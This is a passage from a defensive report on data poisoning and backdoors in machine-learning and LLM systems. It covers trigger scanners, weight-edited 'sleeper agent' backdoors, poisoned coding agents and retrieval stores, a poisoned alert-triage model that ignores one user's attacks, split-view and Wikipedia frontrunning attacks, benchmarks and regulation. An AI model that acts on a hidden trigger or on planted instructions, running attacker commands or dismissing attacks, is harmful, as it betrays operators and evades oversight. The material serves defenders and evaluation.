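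The backdoor survived but needed far more poison than Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of tasks, even with 32 tries at each. That result comes from a single training run. The near-constant number of poisoned documents is therefore well supported for simple behaviours measured straight after poisoning, but not for harmful actions that have to survive every later stage.

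Larger models kept more of the backdoor in these tests but less of the false belief in Graf and colleagues' tests. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the two teams used different models, training data and measures. Neither result justifies assuming that a large model will lose what it learned from poisoned data.

A defender can also use training designed to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which *targeted latent adversarial training* improved removal without the defender knowing the trigger. This method makes harmful changes to the model's internal activity during training and teaches the model to behave well despite them. The paper concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove backdoors, but that specialised training can reduce the risk in the conditions tested.

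### Reconstructing a trigger made of text

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that changes an image classifier's answer. Text needs a different search, because a phrase can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way a pixel can. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the model's memory of its training data. It works roughly as follows:

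1. Prompt the model with the special markers from its conversation format and collect what it writes. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Pick out suspicious strings from this text.
3. Test how each string affects the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied.
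4. Rank the strings by how much they behave like triggers.

The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful responses.

The scanner needs no retraining and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. It needs the model's weights, so customers who only have access through an online service can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and insecure code can take many forms. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six tested models with backdoors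 that made them write insecure code.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested the idea of waiting for a model to reveal its trigger, not every step of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that a broad theme leaves fewer traces in a model's output than a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists other difficult cases, including triggers split across a conversation and backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model.

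A defender can instead look for unusual activity inside the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Some were built without examples of the trigger, so detecting the behaviour may be easier than finding the phrase that causes it.

Recognising a trigger inside a model is not necessarily enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a fixed trigger. The researchers split the models' internal activity into features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch. The researchers already knew the trigger, which made the right features much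 easier to find.

### When the model can act

A person may notice bad text from a backdoored chatbot before acting on it, but a backdoored agent can run a command, change a file or send data before anyone has read its output. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks, so a test of ability would not have exposed them.

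Coding agents are an attractive target because they often have access to private code, passwords and other systems. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack such agents and make them run an attacker's code. The attack comes through the post-training supply chain, so even a builder who starts from a sound pretrained model can be exposed. The builder can filter a downloaded dataset before training, but can only examine or repair a downloaded checkpoint.

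An attacker who can edit the weights may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent a backdoor. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026), so filtering the training data can't stop it. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could identify the unusual edits when they examined the weights. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

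Agents also create new ways for poison to enter training, because developers often train them on recordings of other agents using websites and software. Instructions hidden on a web page can make the recorded agent do something harmful, and an agent trained on the recording learns from it. Developers should check the actions in these recordings as well as the text.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

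Many systems search a collection of documents and give the results to the model along with the user's question. Agents may also keep notes from earlier tasks. Hu and colleagues cite attacks that plant backdoors in an agent's long-term memory or in the collection it searches. They note that these attacks need access an ordinary web user doesn't have. But if the collection automatically adds public web pages, anyone who can edit those pages may have that access.

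This kind of attack changes what the model reads in use but not its weights, so cleaning the training data doesn't prevent it. Repair is simpler because the defender can delete the bad document and any notes the agent made from it, without retraining the model. The main precautions are to control who can add documents, record where each one came from, and prevent text in a document from authorising an action.

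### Limiting the damage from a backdoor nobody has found

Because clean data can't be guaranteed, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control the agent's actions. They recommend *least privilege* (giving the agent only the access its task requires) and *sandboxing* (running it in an environment cut off from other systems). Other options are a list of permitted actions, human approval for risky ones, and a separate program that screens commands before they run.

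Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in one program. If the agent runs under a developer's full account, a triggered command could steal passwords, send private code to an outside server and change other projects. Now suppose the agent works in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the program, holds no passwords and can't connect to unknown servers. The trigger still makes the agent issue the command, but the command can do no more than damage the copy.

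These limits work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, the amount of poison or how the attacker planted it. They also help when the agent makes a mistake unrelated to poisoning. They are especially useful against naturally occurring triggers, since a company can't ban ordinary file locations from its own computers.

They can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. The bug-fixing agent could still write a subtle security flaw into the program, and a developer might accept it. Hu and colleagues call this kind of attack particularly concerning, but their experiments tested only a fixed command. The company therefore needs to review and test the agent's code before using it, and the agent shouldn't be able to approve its own changes.

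### When the harmful action is part of the job

A company that receives thousands of security alerts a day may use a language model to dismiss the harmless ones. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tried to make such a model ignore attacks that appeared to come from one user, "Alice". A sandbox wouldn't stop the model from dismissing those alerts, because dismissing alerts is its job.

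They started with 1,000 invented alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. To poison the data, they added 100 malicious alerts from Alice and labelled them benign. They then fine-tuned two small open-weight models.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on general alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
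| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | No fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

A company comparing the poisoned models with the originals would see a large improvement and might switch. If it did, it would miss all of Alice's malicious alerts.

The experiment is weaker evidence of a *targeted* attack than the last column suggests. About 85% of the general alerts were benign, so a model that dismissed every alert would score about 85%, slightly more than the poisoned models did. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models caught malicious alerts from other users. The cleanly trained Qwen model dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so poisoning accounts for only part of the poisoned Qwen model's failure. All the alerts were short, synthetic and in the same format, unlike a real company's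 logs.

The results still show why overall accuracy is the wrong test for this job. It would be better to count missed attacks separately for each user, as with subgroup poisoning. The company could create harmless test alerts that look like attacks, put different users' names on them, and check whether the model treats them alike.

Karlsen and Eilertsen recommend considering the supplier's reputation and assessing the risks before letting a model make automated decisions. The company can also limit the harm from wrong dismissals. A simple rule could send alerts about known hacking tools to a person, whatever the model decides. Staff could also review a random sample of dismissed alerts. If they check 5% of them and the model has wrongly dismissed 20 attacks, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 60 such attacks, it is 95%. Random checks would therefore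 eventually catch a model that keeps dismissing attacks, but could easily miss an attacker who needs only one alert dismissed.

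## How should a defender choose and test a defence?

No defence described so far stops every kind of poisoning, and some make another attack easier. A defender therefore has to decide which attacks matter most for their own system. They can do this in seven steps:

1. List the attacker's goals that would do the most harm to this system.
2. Work out what an attacker could change: the training inputs, the labels, the training process, the weights, or the inputs at test time.
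3. List what the defender controls, including any trusted data.
4. Choose a defence suited to the most harmful goal that an attacker could realistically pursue.
5. Add one general safeguard, in case the guess about the goal is wrong.
6. Check whether either defence weakens the other or strengthens a different attack.
7. Attack the protected system, using full knowledge of its defences.

Steps 2 and 3 usually rule out many options. For example, a customer who has only the finished weights can't filter the training data. Step 5 calls for a single safeguard because most defences reduce accuracy somewhat, and researchers have tested few combinations.

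### Controls that work whatever the goal

Every poisoning attack has to get altered data or weights into the system. Four ordinary security controls make this harder to do or easier to reverse.

*Access limits* restrict who can add or change training examples, labels and weights. They can also cap the number of examples from any one account or website.

An *audit trail* records every change to the data, who made it and when. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed database that allows additions but no hidden edits. If somebody crops a picture, the database stores the result as a new entry. If the database fails its integrity check before a training run, the builder should hold the run and look for the changes.

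*Source records* show where each example came from and are most useful after an attack. If investigators find 20 poisoned pictures, all from a website that supplied 300, the builder can remove all 300, including any poisoned ones the investigators missed. NIST also describes *poison forensics*, which traces an attack on the finished model back to the training examples responsible.

A *file hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel in an image changes its hash, so a builder can compare hashes to confirm that a file is the same one somebody recorded earlier.

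None of these controls shows that the data was clean when it arrived. In the contractor's attack on the spam filter, the poisoned emails are correctly labelled as spam, so the audit trail would look normal.

### What hashes stop and what they miss

An attacker can poison a public image dataset by buying expired domains that appear in its list of web addresses and captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this *split-view poisoning*, because users may download different pictures from the ones the maintainer listed. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any dataset the paper studied.

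To find out whether people still download these lists, the researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without supplying any pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of tests.

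Hashes can stop this attack. The maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. But many harmless changes also alter the hash. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though presumably someone had only resized most of them or saved them in another format. The researchers looked for signs of a real attack on this dataset and found none.

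*Perceptual hashes* tolerate small changes, so they would keep more pictures. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash, and clean-label poison is often only a small change anyway.

Even exact hashes miss three kinds of problem:

- The picture may already be poisoned when the maintainer calculates its hash. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired. Hashes calculated that day could have certified poison.
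- Users may not check the hashes. For each of two older face datasets that included hashes, only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them.
- A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them.

Hashes also can't stop *frontrunning*, in which an attacker edits a page just before somebody takes a snapshot of it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. Editors may soon undo a malicious edit, but the snapshot keeps it, and a hash only confirms that the snapshot hasn't changed since. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, ignoring bans and limits on editing. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

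The defence is to require an attacker's edit to survive for longer before it can enter a snapshot. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, it would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of them. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections before releasing it. Researchers estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Both methods rely on editors recognising malicious edits, so they work less well against subtle falsehoods.

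### Three systems, three choices

The table applies the procedure to three invented cases.

| System | Most harmful realistic goal | Matched defence | General safeguard | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter retrained on user reports | Blocking good mail | Testing each update on trusted mail | Daily list of blocked messages | Mail from an unfamiliar sender |
| Image classifier fine-tuned on scraped pictures | Backdoor | Repair using trusted pictures | Poison-aware training | An untested kind of trigger |
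| Coding assistant built on downloaded weights | Backdoor that runs harmful commands | Scanning for text triggers | Sandbox and limited access | Subtle flaws in the code it writes |

Suppose a company's spam filter retrains every night on messages that staff have marked as spam or good mail. Anyone can send the company email, and an attacker who takes over staff accounts can also choose the labels. The company controls the data and the training, and has an archive of trusted mail.

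Capping the number of reports per account helps, but not enough. If staff normally send 950 reports a night and an attacker with ten stolen accounts can send five from each, the attacker supplies 5% of that night's reports. In Nelson and colleagues' tests, 1% was enough to make a filter unusable. An attacker can also do without stolen accounts by sending spam that honest staff will report.

The company should therefore test each new version on trusted mail before using it. This applies the idea behind RONI to a whole night's reports at once, so it can catch damage that no single message causes. The company should compare the new version with a fixed older one as well as with yesterday's. If it compared only with yesterday's and allowed errors to rise by 0.2 percentage points a night, an attacker could add 6 points in 30 nights without exceeding the limit.

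Voting over separate models is a poor safeguard for a spam filter. A vote of 50 models can guarantee an answer against at most 25 changes to the training data, and an attacker can send hundreds of emails at almost no cost. A daily list of blocked messages is more useful, because staff can use it to recover legitimate mail whatever caused the mistake.

These two measures don't interfere with each other, but the test could reject a useful update if the trusted mail is out of date. The company's security team could test the defences by copying the contractor's attack, using the names of firms that don't appear in the trusted mail. The team would then count how many of those firms' messages the filter blocks and how many of the blocked messages staff find in the list. A bid from a new supplier is still at risk, since no test covers that sender and staff may overlook an unfamiliar name.

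**The image classifier.** An online marketplace fine-tunes a pretrained network on 50,000 scraped pictures to spot banned goods, such as knives, in sellers' photographs. A dishonest seller could plant a backdoor and then put the trigger in their own listings. Targeted poisoning is also realistic, because the seller can upload the exact file they prepared the attack for. The marketplace could detect a general loss of accuracy by testing the classifier on photographs taken by its own staff.

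The marketplace should assign the labels itself. If it uses captions from the web, an attacker who owns a page controls both the picture and its label. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that an attacker who uses a small patch but doesn't control the labels may need hundreds of poisoned pictures instead of a handful. If the marketplace also takes no more than 50 pictures from any website, supplying 750 would take 15 websites. Stronger clean-label attacks need fewer pictures, so these measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

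Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair is a good choice for the matched defence because it needs few trusted pictures and doesn't require the defender to find the backdoor first. Poison-aware training adds protection against targeted attacks.

The conflict check matters most in this case. Ordinary adversarial training can make small, visible patches on correctly labelled pictures more effective, and checking the labels pushes attackers towards that kind of poison. Poison-aware training may not do this, but the marketplace should test it before relying on it. If it also makes the patch more effective, the marketplace could instead paste patches from other pictures onto the training data, as Geiping and colleagues did.

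The security team should then plant several backdoors in a copy of the data and run the full process. One of these backdoors should use a trigger split into pieces. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests, this kind of trigger survived the repair but was easy to detect, which is a reason to run their detector as well. The marketplace would still be exposed to kinds of trigger the team didn't test, and to a backdoor already in the pretrained network. Regularly checking a random sample of approved listings would limit how long a seller could exploit a backdoor.

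A company downloads an open-weight model to use as a coding assistant and lets it read private code and run commands. The attacker could be the supplier, someone who replaced the model file, or someone who poisoned the text the supplier trained on. The company has no access to the original training data.

The company should first compare the file's hash or signature with the one the supplier published. This can reveal that the file was replaced, but not that it was already poisoned when the supplier published it. NIST warns that models from suppliers may also contain malicious code, so the company should open the file for the first time on an isolated machine.

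The NSA advises customers to ask a model's developer for information about the training data and a certificate that the data contained no *known* compromised material. A developer who hadn't noticed 250 poisoned documents could honestly sign that certificate. It is still useful for choosing between suppliers and for deciding who is responsible if something goes wrong.

A trigger scanner such as Microsoft's suits this case because it needs only the weights. The company should scan the model before and after its own fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can activate some backdoors. The sandbox and access limits from the previous section protect against commands that the scanner isn't designed to detect.

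The company could test these defences by planting two backdoors in a copy of the model. One would make the model run a fixed command when its input contains an ordinary file path, and the other would make it write insecure code. The company should also assume that the scanner misses both, and measure what the assistant can still reach. A subtle security flaw could pass through the sandbox as part of the assistant's normal work, so catching it may depend on a human reviewer.

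### Why published success rates vary so much

A published result describes one attack in one set-up. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated the original tests of four attacks and then changed one detail at a time.

| Attack | Success in the original set-up | Change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | Randomly flipping and cropping training pictures | 51% |
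| Feature collision | 92% | Mirroring the target picture | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | Randomly flipping and cropping training pictures | 19% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | Training a ResNet-18 instead of an older network | 18% |

All three attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim used a different type of network from the one the attacker had planned for. Some of the original tests were also narrow. The convex polytope tests used only ships and frogs, and the hidden-trigger tests on random pairs of CIFAR-10 classes had only ten trials. In several "fine-tuning" tests, the network had already seen the same pictures during pretraining, which wouldn't normally happen.

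The researchers then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. It picks targets at random, limits each colour change to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and usually runs 100 trials. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Attack | Last layer retrained, attacker knows the network | Last layer retrained, attacker doesn't know it | Whole network trained from scratch |
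|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The strongest attack in one column can be weak in another. For example, Bullseye Polytope is a serious threat if the builder uses a well-known public network that the attacker can guess, but a much smaller one if the attacker guesses wrong.

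An attack with a low success rate in this benchmark may still be harmful. The label-consistent backdoor succeeded 1% of the time here, but almost 100% of the time in the tests of ABL described earlier. One likely reason is that the benchmark also applies its limit of 8 to the trigger patch in the training pictures, which makes the patch very faint. An attacker willing to use a visible patch wouldn't have to keep to that limit.

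Schwarzschild and colleagues covered only targeted attacks and backdoors on image classifiers, and did not rank defences. The later studies by Abad, Xu, Alex and their colleagues, described earlier, filled some of these gaps. Between them, they found that results also depend on the defence's set-up, the chosen target and the number of attackers, which makes it harder to justify choosing a defence from a single published score.

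### What a credible test reports

A defender reading a paper or a supplier's claims should look for the following:

- The attack's success rate with and without the defence, in the same set-up. A defence can't prove much against an attack that already fails.
- Clean accuracy with and without the defence, on both poisoned and unpoisoned data.
- The number of poisoned examples as well as their share of the data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates varied with no consistent trend.
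- The size of each change, and whether the attacker controlled the labels.
- The network, training method and length of training, and any overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data.
- What the attacker knew about the model and the defence.
- How the researchers chose the targets, how many trials they ran, and how much the results varied.
- How much trusted data and computing time the defence needs, and how many clean examples it discards.
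- The result of an adaptive attack.

The number of trials matters even when a defence stops every attack in a test. Poison-aware training stopped gradient matching in all 20 trials, but an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. An attack with a 3% success rate would be about as likely to fail 100 times in a row.

Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping 5% of the digit labels lowered a random forest's accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, while flipping 10% lowered it by only 0.35. Both results come from one random seed and 2,000 test images, so the difference between them is four images.

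Adaptive attacks are the hardest part of the test to do well. The tester has to identify what the defence relies on, such as the poison standing out or the trigger being small, and design poison that breaks that assumption. They should first confirm that the poison works on an undefended model, because a badly made attack can make a defence look successful. NIST describes work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. Those defences were against adversarial examples, but Koh and colleagues' success against five poisoning filters supports using the same approach for poisoning.

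### Official guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is the most useful official source for matching a defence to the attacker's goal, because it lists mitigations by type of attack. It uses "availability" in the broad sense explained in the first section, and "model poisoning" to mean tampering with the model itself.

| NIST's class | Main mitigations | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Monitoring accuracy, cleaning data, robust training | Monitoring may reveal the damage only after training |
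| Targeted | Access controls, cleaning data, source and integrity records, differential privacy | Very hard to defend against; privacy methods can reduce accuracy |
| Backdoor | Cleaning data, reconstructing triggers, inspecting and repairing models, certificates | Most methods assume image classifiers and fixed triggers |
| Model poisoning | Screening updates in shared training, inspecting and repairing models | Protection against a dishonest supplier is an open problem |

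The list helps with a first choice but doesn't show how well each method works. For instance, it includes differential privacy for targeted attacks, but differential privacy was a poor defence against Bullseye Polytope in Geiping and colleagues' tests.

*AI Data Security* organises its advice mainly by where the data comes from, so it is stronger on access, signatures and hashes. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and caption from a web crawl only if the pair appears on many websites. If an organisation can't check crawled data properly, the agencies advise it not to use the data until better systems for establishing trust exist.

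Two of the agencies' other suggestions need care. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison, which they say works only if there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this protects language models only weakly. The other is to treat sudden changes in performance as a sign of attack and gradual changes as a sign that the world has changed. But a backdoor may cause no visible change, and an attacker can poison a spam filter gradually.

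Japan's AI Safety Institute takes a third approach, sorting attacks by technical method. Its paper *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) criticises NIST's classes for overlapping and covers five of them with a single "data poisoning" category. This is simpler for a first list of threats, but a defender still needs the finer divisions to choose a defence.

### The EU AI Act

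Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. It doesn't prescribe a particular defence or set a maximum attack success rate, so a provider still has to choose and justify its own measures.

This duty does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

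Many systems will fall outside Article 15 even then. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, describes a safety component as a system intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system that only assists users or adds convenience doesn't qualify. An ordinary spam filter is therefore unlikely to be covered, but a camera system that stops a machine when someone comes too close could be.

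The amended Act also refers to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this provision began to apply. A provider planning to rely on it should check that the declaration covers poisoning.
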